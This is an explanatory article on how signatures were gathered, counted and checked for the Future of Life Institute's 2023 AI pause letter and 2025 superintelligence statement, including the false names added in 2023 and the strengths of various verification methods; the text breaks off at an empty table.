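# Signature counts and verification in the 2023 AI pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement

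## The two statements and how people signed them

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI). It has published two demands about AI and invited the public to sign them. "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (the pause letter), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, asked developers to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The "Statement on Superintelligence" (the superintelligence statement), released on 22 October 2025, called for a ban on building AI that outperforms all humans.

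The web page for *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) shows the Future of Life Institute's running signature counts for both texts, with 31,810 for the letter and 134,015 for the statement. The statement's count is about four times the letter's, but this means four times the support only if both counts measure the same kind of thing.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded FLI in 2014 with the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and two others. It now has over 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. FLI has circulated open letters since 2015, when it released one on research priorities for AI. Hendrix (2023) reported in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* that Elon Musk was a funder and adviser of FLI when the pause letter came out. Musk was also the letter's most prominent signatory.

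### What each text asks for

The pause letter runs to about 600 words, excluding footnotes. Its central request is that all AI labs "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model by processing large amounts of data on many computer chips. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had launched GPT-4, then its newest model, on 14 March, eight days before the date on the letter. The letter calls for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs cannot arrange this quickly, it calls for governments to impose a moratorium.

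Besides the pause, the letter asks labs and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. It also lists policies for governments to adopt, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published on 31 March, stress that the pause would not stop AI research in general or the use of products already on the market. They suggest the limit could be an amount of computation per training run, though neither the letter nor the FAQs name an amount.

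Anyone who signed the letter therefore signed all of it, and not everyone liked every part. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who signed, told Reuters that the letter "isn't perfect, but the spirit is right". FLI conceded in the FAQs that its signatories did not fully agree with it.

The superintelligence statement is a single sentence of 30 words (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". It names no company, model, deadline or enforcement body. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed both texts, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

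The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has a context note above the sentence that is roughly three times as long. The note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it more loosely as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. (FLI's site now dates the release to March 2026, but the text is from the October 2025 launch.) The difference between "most" and "essentially all" probably mattered little to people deciding whether to sign, though it could matter a lot to a lawyer.

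The context note also says the purpose is to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge here means that people hold a view, know that others share it, and know that those others know it is shared. The list of names is central to that aim because it is meant to show readers who else agrees.

### Invited names and the open form

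For both statements, FLI privately asked well-known people to sign before launch. At launch, it put their names at the top of the page, above a web form that anyone could use to sign.

FLI's staff wrote the 2023 letter in consultation with Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. According to the FAQs, the other signatories did not help draft the letter and learned of it only when they were asked to sign. Early signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI.

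FLI sought a much wider range of signatories for the 2025 statement. The first names included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most honoured scientists in AI, as well as Prince Harry and Meghan, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. O'Brien took the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to reach President Trump's political base. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had also written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers, without expecting them to sign. Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Mostaque signed both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, so adding the two totals would count some people twice.

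Everyone else could sign through a form, which is still on the pause letter's page under the heading "Add your name to the list". Some readers discussed whether to use it on the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism. In the comments under Stein-Perlman (2023), *FLI open letter*, Tristan Williams wondered whether to sign, and pictured a stranger coming across "Tristan Williams, Tea Brewer" and asking what he was doing there. Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, replied that the more signatures the better. Both positions were reasonable, but Williams's worry implies that the list is for people whose judgement carries weight, while Colbourn's reply implies that it is a count of supporters.

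Nearly all the signatures came through the form. Hardin's release put the initial signatories in the hundreds, and by that evening FLI was advertising more than 15,000. The campaign's sharing kit, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, offers ready-made social media posts that ask followers to sign, and a template for those who want to sign on behalf of an organisation and add its logo.

Both campaigns used a press embargo between gathering the invited names and opening the public form. Under an embargo, an organisation gives journalists a text early and they agree not to publish anything before a set hour. Reporters get time to read and to phone people for comment, and the organisation gets many stories at once. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) is time-stamped 4:01 a.m. UTC on 22 October, one minute past midnight in New York, as one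 would expect of a story held until an embargo ended.

A page under embargo often has to work before the public is meant to see it, so that invited signers can sign, journalists can read and link to the text, and staff can test the form. If the page has no password, anyone who receives the link can use the form. Something like this went wrong in 2023. According to FLI's FAQs, people shared the embargoed letter on social media too early, and some of them added other people's names to the list before FLI was ready to publish widely. Because of those false entries, a "signatory" can only mean a person whose name they or someone else entered in support of the text.

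The embargo may also explain why each statement has two dates. The pause letter gives its publication date as 22 March 2023, but Hendrix reported its launch on 29 March, and Stein-Perlman posted about it at 04:04 that day. The superintelligence statement came out on 22 October 2025, but FLI's index of open letters dates it to 22 September. In each case, the earlier date could be when the text was ready for invited signers, but this is a guess because FLI does not explain either gap. The number of signatures per day depends on which date is used as the start.

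### The second route through Ekō

People could sign the pause letter through one form and the superintelligence statement through two, because the campaign group Ekō ran a parallel petition with the same demand. Ekō, known until 2023 as SumOfUs, organises online campaigns to hold corporations to account and can write to its own members.

FLI adds Ekō's signatures to its own. When the counter on the statement's page stood at 71,390, the total included 5,000 signatures "from the same petition by Ekō", or about 7 percent, according to a line beneath it. The 5,000 is too round to be a live count. FLI most likely entered it by hand as an approximation, in which case the counter was never exact.

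The combined total was in use within days of the launch. On Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events, someone opened a market on how many signatures the statement would have by the end of October 2025. *How many total signatures will the "Statement on Superintelligence" have by Halloween* specified that the number at the top of the page, "including the Eko petition", would settle the bets.

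Some people may have signed through Ekō rather than FLI for privacy. On the day of the launch, plex (2025) told EA Forum readers in *Statement on Superintelligence* that they could use either site. In a footnote, plex guessed, with a question mark, that Ekō's version involved less checking, protected signers' privacy and fed into the total. Colbourn, commenting the next day, recommended one version for wide sharing and the other for people who wanted their names to be public. These are two users' impressions, which neither FLI nor Ekō has confirmed in its own words.

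If they are right, anonymous signers were anonymous to the public but not to the organiser, who would still hold whatever details they had entered. An anonymous signature raises the count without adding a name to the list, so outsiders can't look it up and people whose names were misused can't notice. Someone could also have signed on both sites and been counted twice, unless FLI and Ekō compared their records. It is unclear from the line about 5,000 signatures whether they did.

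### Submitted, displayed and reported totals

"The number of signatures" can mean three numbers. The submitted total is the number of entries people have sent through the form. The displayed total is the number of names on the public list. The reported total is the figure on the page's counter, in a press release or in a news story.

A made-up example shows how much signature counts can differ without anyone lying. Suppose a form receives 1,000 entries, of which 50 have unconfirmed email addresses, 20 are duplicates and 130 are awaiting staff review. The submitted total is 1,000 and the displayed total is 800. If a partner's petition adds 100 unnamed signatures, the counter could show 800, 900, 1,000 or 1,100, depending on whether it includes the partner's signatures and whether it counts entries on arrival or after checking. A journalist's figure of "about 1,000" would be roughly right for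 any of these counts.

During the launch of the pause letter, the displayed total was lower than the submitted total because FLI stopped showing new names for a while so that its staff could catch up with checking. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* quotes the notice then shown above a list of over 1,100 names, which said that FLI was "still collecting signatures but pausing their appearance on the letter". Only FLI knew how many of the entries it had received were missing from the page.

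Even in normal times, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) checks signatures before listing them. In a note posted with its 2015 letter on research priorities, FLI says that every signature it publishes goes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and review by a member of its data vetting team. If FLI treats its later texts the same way, the displayed total should always be somewhat lower than the number submitted.

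Reported totals are the least precise of the three, because writers round them and add their own descriptions of the signers. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from the weeks after the 2025 launch, gives the total as "over" 65,000 in its headline and "almost" 65,000 in its text. A more important discrepancy concerns who signed. In September 2023, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* attributed the pause letter to more than 30,000 "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders". That fairly describes the people the institute had invited, but most of the 30,000 signed through a form open to anyone.

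## False names on the March 2023 letter

For roughly a day, readers kept finding people on the pause letter's list who had not signed, and FLI then stopped showing new names. Reporters and forum users identified at least five false entries: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft; Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; the rapper Ja Rule; and Xi Jinping, the president of China. The real number was probably higher, because outsiders are unlikely to notice a false entry under a name they don't know.

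### The order of events

The letter officially came out at about midnight in New York, as Tuesday 28 March 2023 turned into Wednesday. Perrigo's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023), a story in TIME magazine, has a time stamp of 12:01 a.m., which suggests an embargo that ended at midnight. (All times here are New York time.)

Altman's name was already on the list on Tuesday night, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by the insurance trade site Carrier Management (2023). Gorrell, who covered the story for the news site Pirate Wires, reported that the names of Altman and Gates were at the top of the list before the embargo lifted.

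Altman's name was the more surprising, since he seemed to be asking his own company to stop work on its next model. Wired's report, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, quotes an early draft of the letter that asked labs to pause systems "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". Those words are not in the final letter, and OpenAI told Wired it was not training GPT-5.

LeCun denied signing the letter on Twitter that evening. A commenter linked to the denial under the copy of Stein-Perlman's post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The post number in that link, which encodes the time of posting, corresponds to 10:55 p.m. on Tuesday, about an hour before the embargo ended. Another commenter wrote that LeCun had been on the list "briefly" and that someone at FLI seemed to be deleting false entries as they noticed them.

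Gorrell emailed FLI on Tuesday night to ask about Altman and Gates. Anthony Aguirre, then FLI's vice-president and board secretary, replied that both signatures were fake. He said FLI had removed them and "tightened our vetting process" as soon as it learned of them.

Gorrell reported that Altman's name appeared again despite the tighter vetting, after the embargo had lifted and the letter had spread on Twitter. On Wednesday, Ja Rule seemed to be at the top of the list too. Gorrell took this for a joke based on the comedian Dave Chappelle's routine about the absurdity of wanting to hear from Ja Rule after the September 11 attacks.

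Someone also signed as Xi Jinping, of the "Poeple's Republic of China", with a list of honours after the name. In the LessWrong thread under Stein-Perlman's post, one commenter agreed that the misspelling cast doubt on the signature. Another objected that Xi does hold all those honours.

FLI added checks on Wednesday. At 6:01 a.m. a user called JWS noted under Stein-Perlman's EA Forum post that the form "now includes an email validation". A spokesperson for the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit whose executive director had signed, told Bloomberg that a person now had to review each new name before it went up. FLI also stopped displaying new names that day. In a notice above the list, it attributed this to "high demand" and did not mention false names, but said that the signatures near the top were "all independently and directly verified".

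In its FAQs of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute blamed the false names on the early leak of the embargoed letter and called the additions malicious. It said it had since improved its process and that all the names at the top were genuine.

It is unclear how long FLI kept new names off the page, but the backlog may have been large. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave the total on 31 March as more than 1,800 signatures, while FLI's FAQs of the same date gave figures of over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. FLI may have counted entries that it had received but not yet displayed. It may also have updated the figures later, since it describes the FAQs as a live document.

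### How much the leak explains

FLI's explanation can be checked against the times at which the false names were on the list.

| Name | Before the embargo ended | After the embargo ended | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Yes, a second time | Gorrell; Carrier Management for Tuesday night |
| Bill Gates | Yes | No report of a return | Gorrell |
| Yann LeCun | Yes, judging by the time of the denial | Unclear | Link in the LessWrong thread under Stein-Perlman's post |
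| Ja Rule | No report | Yes, on Wednesday | Gorrell |
| Xi Jinping | Unclear | Probably | Comments in the same thread, which discussed the letter after its release |

The leak is a good explanation for the first three false entries. People outside FLI's circle had the link on Tuesday evening, the form accepted whatever they typed, and at least three famous names appeared before the official release. But the Ja Rule entry and the second Altman entry appeared after the release, when anyone could find the page, and after FLI had told a reporter that it had tightened its vetting.

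A more generous version of FLI's account is that the leak deprived it of its last few hours of preparation. On Wednesday afternoon Larks, another EA Forum user, wondered under Stein-Perlman's post whether the embargo had been broken before FLI was fully ready. This is possible, particularly if FLI brought the release forward because of the leak, though nobody has reported that it did. If it didn't, the page was going to open to the public at midnight anyway. JWS's "now" suggests that the email check was added only after people had started complaining, so the form probably went public without it.

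The false names got onto the page because FLI displayed names before checking them. The leak seems to explain only why they started on Tuesday evening. Without it, pranksters would probably have found the same form a few hours later.

Nobody has publicly established who made the entries or how many people were involved. Their motive can't be determined from entries in a web form. FLI called the additions malicious, while The Verge's *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause* warned readers about reports that people were adding names "as a joke", and gave Altman's as the example.

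The number of false entries is also unknown. Five of the roughly 1,100 names then on display would be less than half of one percent, but that is a minimum, because it includes only people famous enough for strangers to question their presence. If someone signed up a former colleague or an obscure professor, the entry could have stayed on the list until that person happened to look.

The best evidence of how long the entries stayed up is for the first Altman entry and the Gates entry. FLI had removed both by the time Aguirre answered Gorrell on Tuesday night, but nobody recorded when they first appeared. FLI could presumably settle most of this from its own records.

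I would add one puzzle about position.

FLI put its invited signers at the top of the list, but Gorrell also found Altman, Gates and Ja Rule there. The software may have sorted new entries to the top, or FLI's staff may have moved recognisable names up without contacting those people. The second explanation would reflect worse on FLI, but no published account gives the cause.

### Four complaints in one story

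Much of the coverage mixed the false names with other objections to the letter. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported in a single sentence that signatories "walked back their positions", that some notable signatures were fake, and that many AI researchers disagreed with the letter. All three claims were true, but only the fake signatures were errors in the list.

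The false names included both impersonations and jokes. An ordinary reader could have believed that Sam Altman, Bill Gates or Yann LeCun had signed, but Xi Jinping's name was an obvious joke, and Ja Rule's probably was too. The distinction depends on the reader, since a technology reporter who knew OpenAI well could take Altman's name for a joke when other people believed it was real.

The signatories who "walked back" their support were real people. Emad Mostaque, for instance, tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was "the best idea". Ken Holstein, a human-computer interaction researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, asked FLI to remove his name a day after signing, according to *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. His entry was accurate when he made it and would have become misleading only if FLI had left it up.

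The letter cited 12 pieces of research in its footnotes, and Reuters found four experts who were unhappy about how FLI had used their work. They were not on the list of signatories. Three of them, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the risks of large language models. Bender wrote on Twitter that the paper's concerns had never been about "too powerful AI" but about matters such as the concentration of power and damage to the information ecosystem. The fourth, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, said that AI could worsen risks such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence.

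Tegmark replied that citing people only meant "we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not that they endorsed the letter. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and whose work the letter also cited, stood by its contents. The argument was about FLI's use of evidence, not whether the signatures were real, although a reader who saw only the word "disown" in the headline could easily have thought that signatories were pulling out.

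Later coverage merged the stories further. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, a South Korean report based largely on The Guardian's, put the fake signatures in the headline but devoted much of its text to the cited researchers. It also said the letter became public on 22 March. Readers who trusted that date might have thought the false names had been up for more than a week.

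The corrections to these stories did little to separate false signatures from signatories' reservations. Reuters corrected its article to call the Musk Foundation a major donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) rather than the primary one, a change unrelated to signatures. Wired updated its story late on Wednesday to reflect the final text of the letter and to add Holstein's request. FLI's FAQs also used one question to cover both signatories who had "hedged their responses" and people who "claim they never signed". FLI began its answer by saying that signatories need not agree with everything, which addresses reservations like Mostaque's but not LeCun's complaint that he never signed.

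### Why Altman's name misled more than Xi's

A false name does the most harm when readers have some reason to believe it. Altman had a plausible reason to sign, because the letter quoted OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and replied, "We agree. That point is now." Two months later, Altman did sign a different open letter, on the risk of extinction from AI (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

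LeCun's false signature was believable because he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who had signed. People who followed LeCun's views would have been suspicious, but most readers of a list know little about a scientist beyond the name and job title.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Altman would sign, and a 2 percent chance that a prankster would add his name if he didn't. On seeing his name, the reader should be about 85 percent sure that he signed: 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02). If the reader thinks Xi has a 1 in 100,000 chance of signing and the same 2 percent chance of being added by a prankster, then on seeing Xi's name, the reader should put the chance that he signed at only about 1 in 2,000.

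A reader who sees Xi on the list, though, should also conclude that pranks are far more common than 2 percent. Raising that figure to 50 percent lowers confidence in Altman's signature from 85 percent to about 18 percent. An obvious joke therefore helps readers doubt believable fakes, but it also makes them doubt real signers unless they have other evidence that those people signed.

Believable fakes also take more work to correct. An OpenAI spokesperson had to tell Bloomberg that Altman had not signed. An FLI spokesperson told Narayan, Hu and colleagues the same for *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’*, the main Reuters report on the launch. LeCun issued his own denial. Anyone who saw the list on Tuesday night and missed these corrections could have still believed that the head of OpenAI wanted to stop training its next model.

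### The dispute over whether to trust the list

The false names immediately damaged trust. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell privately that they were "shocked" by some of the names and "didn't trust any of it" because the list was "basically impossible to vet". Kareem Carr, a graduate student in biostatistics, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "not convinced of the vetting process". A user copied his post into *The Open Letter to "Pause All AI Development"*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board.

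Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who were themselves worried about AI. In the LessWrong thread under Stein-Perlman's post, a commenter who had helped to run an earlier petition described a simple alternative, which was to read every name before adding it. That petition's organisers had checked for new names every hour or two and held back any they were unsure about. The commenter guessed that emailing prominent signers would have delayed their names by 6 to 48 hours. The commenter thought deleting fakes afterwards was less useful, because LeCun had already heard about his false entry and most of the reputational damage had been done.

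The critics had a strong case. FLI wanted the signatories' names to give the letter some of its weight, but it published names without knowing whether those people had agreed to sign. Worse, Altman's name appeared again after FLI had said the problem was fixed, so readers had good reason to discount its next assurance.

In a Bloomberg report reprinted by Carrier Management, FLI's Aguirre responded that all of the "top signatories on the list have been independently verified", but that doing the same for the whole list "exceeds our capacity". One LessWrong commenter similarly argued that the harm would be limited as long as the top 40 names were sound. Another replied that FLI had "definitely not" validated the top 40 when the letter went up.

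That reply was right about Tuesday night, when Altman and Gates were at the top. But Aguirre's claim holds up well for the names that remained, because much of the evidence for them doesn't depend on FLI. Krystal Hu of Reuters confirmed that Musk and Mostaque had signed. Gary Marcus and Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, discussed their signatures with reporters. Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* points to an article in which Bengio explained why he signed, and quotes him as saying he probably would not have signed a year earlier.

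The rest of the list had no such support. Vice reported that FLI had confirmed that all signatories were "independently verified through direct communication", which is hard to reconcile with Aguirre's remark about capacity. Either someone at FLI overstated the checking, or Vice applied an assurance about the top of the list to the whole list. Aguirre's version is much more believable, since FLI would otherwise have had to contact more than 1,000 people within about a day of the launch.

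## What checking a signature can establish

Petition organizers can list someone who did not sign (a false inclusion), as happened with Altman on the pause letter, or their checks can drop or delay someone who did sign (a false exclusion). Readers argue about false inclusions because anyone can see the name, whereas false exclusions are almost invisible and the person affected may never find out. Tighter checking usually means fewer false inclusions and more false exclusions, but some checks balance the two much better than others.

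### Filters, inboxes and human readers

Spam and duplicate filters are the check that takes the least effort. Software flags signs of automated entry, such as hundreds of submissions within a minute, and names or addresses that were already submitted. An entry that passes is probably neither a bot's work nor an obvious repeat, but the filters don't identify who typed it. Someone who enters a celebrity's name once will get through, and so will someone who signs twice from two email addresses.

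Filters need data, so signers give up some privacy. Survival and Flourishing .Com runs OpenLetter.net, a platform for open letters. Its *Privacy Policy* (2023) lists browser identifiers and IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, among the data it may collect, partly to fight fraud. Filters can also exclude real signers. Two people called John Smith may look like one, and a cap on entries per IP address could block colleagues who share a university's network.

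With email confirmation, the site sends a link to the address on the form and waits for someone to click it. A click shows that whoever submitted the entry can read that inbox, but not that the inbox belongs to the person named. A prankster who types Altman's real address can't confirm the entry, but could open a free account in Altman's name within a few minutes and confirm it from there. The check therefore works well against impulsive jokes but badly against anyone determined. Change.org, the large petition site, uses email confirmation but allows pseudonyms and does not verify identities.

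Email confirmation probably loses more genuine signers than people expect. According to the help page *How signature confirmation works on Change.org*, people who sign while logged out must confirm by email before their signature counts towards the petition's goal. The page also covers what to do if the email never arrives, the link leads to a login page, or you signed days ago and never confirmed. The Center for AI Safety has a page that apologises to people whose link has expired and asks them to try again.

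On Change.org, people fill in the form before confirming by email, so someone who misses the email may believe they have signed. The Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement by mathematicians and others about AI in mathematics, has people confirm first. The emailed link works once, lasts 20 minutes and leads to the signing form, according to the declaration's *Verify by Email* page. People who miss the email therefore know they haven't signed. The page also warns that universities' mail filters sometimes hold automated messages, which is a problem for a petition aimed at academics.

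Next, a person reads each entry and decides whether it is believable. A reviewer would have rejected Xi Jinping's entry at a glance, although it could have come from a working email address. But this review tests only whether an entry is plausible. If someone enters an obscure professor's name with the right university, the reviewer has no reason to object without also checking the email address or contacting the professor.

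Reviewing a list as long as the pause letter's, with 31,810 names, would also take one person about 265 hours at half a minute per entry. Reviewers, especially tired ones, might delete genuine entries because real people can have odd names and jobs.

### Work addresses and researcher identifiers

A confirmed work email address is much better evidence of a signer's identity than a confirmed free one, because an outsider can't easily get an inbox at OpenAI or Stanford. Before launching its May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the Center for AI Safety built a system that required signers to confirm their work addresses. Staff still had to investigate some entries because they weren't sure the address belonged to the person named.

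A work address doesn't show which person at the organisation signed. Tens of thousands of students and staff may share a university's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. Signers of the Leiden Declaration get a "verified email" badge if they confirm an address at a recognised academic domain, but the declaration's *Terms of participation* warn that the badge doesn't validate the affiliation that the signer typed in.

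Requiring confirmation from a work email address is a problem for people who don't have one, such as retired researchers and the self-employed, and for those who would rather not use theirs. For example, an employee of an AI company who wants to sign a text against the company's plans may not want the confirmation email to go through the company's mail server.

Researchers can instead sign in with ORCID, a nonprofit that issues free identifying numbers so that databases can tell apart scientists with the same name. Like email confirmation, signing in proves control of an account, but an ORCID account also has a public history. An impersonator would have great trouble faking a history to which journals and universities have been adding entries for ten years. A profile created yesterday proves little more than an email address does, since anyone can register. ORCID also lets users display the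 domains of email addresses they have confirmed, marked with a green tick, which gives readers a little more evidence.

The Leiden organisers recommend ORCID to those who have it. The Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* says that people who sign this way need not have their email address stored, and each gets a badge that links to their profile. Of 100 entries on the *Signatories* page, which gives a total of 4,440, 82 have the ORCID badge, 12 have the email badge and 6 have neither. Those six probably confirmed an address outside the list of academic domains. The ORCID share would be far lower in a petition for the general public, because most people have no ORCID number and no reason to want one.

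### Public declarations and direct contact

When a person announces on their own website or social media account that they have signed, anyone can check the signature without trusting the organiser. This check can still fail if the account is an impostor's, and the evidence disappears if the person deletes the post. Signers also have to make an announcement separate from the list. Well-known people often do this, but few others will, and nobody can do it while staying anonymous.

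Direct contact means that the organiser asks the person whether they signed. How much this proves depends on the channel. A message to the address entered on the form proves no more than an email confirmation. A call to a number on the person's university page is much stronger evidence, because an impersonator would have to control that number too. Even then, an assistant may answer for a busy person, and outsiders have to trust the organiser that the conversation took place. Direct contact is also the slowest and most expensive check.

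The Leiden Declaration's organisers give a badge to signers whose identity a moderator has confirmed by hand. The moderator can rely on an institutional web page that names the signer, an ORCID record that matches the stated affiliation, a different institutional email account belonging to the signer, or earlier correspondence with the working group. Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. A faculty web page shows that a professor of that name exists, but an impersonator could have found the same page. It helps only when something else, such as a confirmed address listed on the page, connects the professor to the entry. The organisers don't publish the reason for each badge, so readers can't tell which evidence the moderator used.

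### FLI's two levels

FLI divides the names on some of its lists into two levels. On the signatories list for its research-priorities letter, the Future of Life Institute (2016) describes "verified" signatures as those it has taken "one or more extra steps to confirm as legitimate". The extra step can be direct contact or a public declaration viewable online. All other published names have passed only the basic checks that FLI applies to every signature, so FLI has not necessarily contacted those people.

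The scheme is sensible because it lets FLI spend its limited staff time on the names that readers are likely to rely on, while everyone else can still sign. But it works only if readers can tell the levels apart, and FLI makes this harder by also describing the basic checks as "forms of verification". If a journalist asked whether FLI had verified all the signatures, FLI could truthfully say yes, and the journalist could wrongly conclude that every signature had gone through more than the basic checks.

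It is less clear which letters the scheme covers. The list for the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016) has exactly the same explanation, so FLI probably wrote it as standard text. Both lists date from February 2016, but the explanation may be much newer. FLI gives no date for it, though it was in place by June 2025. *FLI Open Letters*, FLI's index of its campaigns, lists the two lists separately from their letters.

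The pause letter has no such separate entry. Its page links to the full list of signatories and gives an address for anyone who thinks the Future of Life Institute (FLI) added their signature in error, but it does not explain the two levels. There is therefore no proof that the scheme applies to the pause letter, though FLI had a similar process by the end of March 2023, with an email check, a human reviewer and direct verification for the names at the top.

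It is unclear whether the Future of Life Institute (FLI) rechecked the older signatures. More than 1,100 names were already on display when it stopped showing new ones, and some of them had gone up before the form had an email check. In its FAQs, FLI vouched only for the names at the top and did not mention rechecking the rest. It could easily have sent each address a confirmation link, but nobody has reported that it did.

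There is even less reason to assume that the two levels apply to the superintelligence statement, which has its own website. That site carries OpenLetter.net's *Privacy Policy*, which describes a different approach. Users may be able to rate whether other signers are who they claim to be and how notable they are. The platform may use these ratings to order the names and decide whether to hide some of them.

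OpenLetter.net reasons that a bigger letter attracts more fake signatures but also more people who can help find them. Signers judge whether other signers are real by looking at their details and linked accounts. The platform uses an algorithm to combine these judgements, based on published work about networks of people who rate each other. In the published method, a person's score is the average of the ratings they receive, with more weight given to fair raters. Raters are treated as less fair when their ratings differ from the final scores of the people they rated. The software repeats both calculations until the results stabilize.

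This is a clever way to check 100,000 names without hiring anyone, but it has obvious weaknesses. The reviewers are amateurs who don't know the signers, so they can judge only whether a profile looks real. A group of fake signers could also vouch for each other, and their scores would look consistent if few outsiders rated them. The policy describes only what the platform "may" do, so it is unclear whether FLI used crowd ratings for the 2025 statement. The signatures from Ekō are another gap, because they came through a different organisation's form.

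### Publishing first or holding names back

In March 2023, FLI published names first and deleted the false ones when it learned of them. With this approach, signers see their names at once, the list grows while reporters are paying attention, and readers do some of the work of finding fakes. But each fake stays up until somebody notices it, and the most believable ones are the hardest to notice.

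The petition mentioned earlier, whose organisers read every name, asked the New York Times in June 2020 not to print the real name of the blogger Scott Alexander. Two organisers shared the reading, and they said it kept out a number of fake signatures. It also meant that new names appeared in batches during the day.

FLI could probably have done the same. At half a minute each, 1,100 names would have taken about nine hours, or an afternoon for two or three volunteers. FLI argued that it lacked the capacity to verify everyone, which is a reasonable explanation for not contacting every signatory directly, but it doesn't explain why nobody read the names before they were published.

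Two months later, the Center for AI Safety held back names from its extinction statement and got the opposite complaint. Shortly after the launch, one supporter objected that no new signatures seemed to have appeared since at least a day before the announcement. He said that if he persuaded somebody famous to sign, that person would look for their name and not find it. He had already heard from someone who was impressed by the signatories but thought the organisation seemed untrustworthy. He also said that academics wanted to see which of their colleagues had signed, and that public attention would fade quickly.

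A person helping with the launch replied that the team had published some new names and was working around the clock on the others, which would take days. Part of the delay came from deciding whether each signer was notable enough to list, which was separate from checking for fakes. Some genuine signers had overlooked the confirmation email, so the team made the email more eye-catching and added a warning to the form to expect it. After the complaint, the team told signers that their names wouldn't appear immediately.

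The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories had a better reputation than the pause letter's, though its stated verification standard was modest. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described signatories as verified "through email confirmation or personal contact", so a name could have qualified through email alone. The difference was probably that staff looked at names before publishing them and had far fewer to look at.

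The Leiden Declaration combines the two approaches. A 17-member working group spent eight months on the text, and it had 37 verified signatories on its first day, as The Next Web reported. The law firm McDermott's *When mathematicians push back* dates the declaration's publication to June 2026. The site approves low-risk entries automatically and sends the others to a moderator, with a target of 24 hours. If abuse gets worse, the rules allow the organisers to review every entry, limit entries per IP address or pause signing. FLI had no such rule and had to improvise its pause in the middle of a launch.

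The organisers also have a process for removing false names. Signers can withdraw by signing in again with the method they first used, but victims of impersonation can't do this because the link would go to the impersonator's inbox. Instead, victims or anyone else who notices can report the entry, and reviewers try to confirm the victim's identity another way. If the case is still ambiguous, the organisers write to the address used for signing and wait seven days. They remove the name if nobody replies or the dispute remains unresolved.

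Under that last rule, a genuine signer who is away for a week could lose their place. It still seems the right choice, because that person can sign again, but someone wrongly shown as supporting a text they oppose may have to explain themselves to colleagues or the press.

Holding back famous names until they are verified is clearly better, because a few hours' delay does little harm and a fake signature can end up in a headline. For everyone else, publishing after an email check seems defensible if there is a quick way to remove a name.

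### How checking changes the total

An invented example shows how much these choices can affect a count. Suppose 100,000 entries arrive, of which 3,000 are false. A medium check catches 80 percent of the false entries but also loses 10 percent of the genuine ones, mostly from people who never clicked the link. That leaves 600 false and 87,300 genuine entries, so the total falls to 87,900 and the false share falls from 3 percent to about 0.7 percent.

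| Check | False entries left | Genuine entries left | Total | False share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
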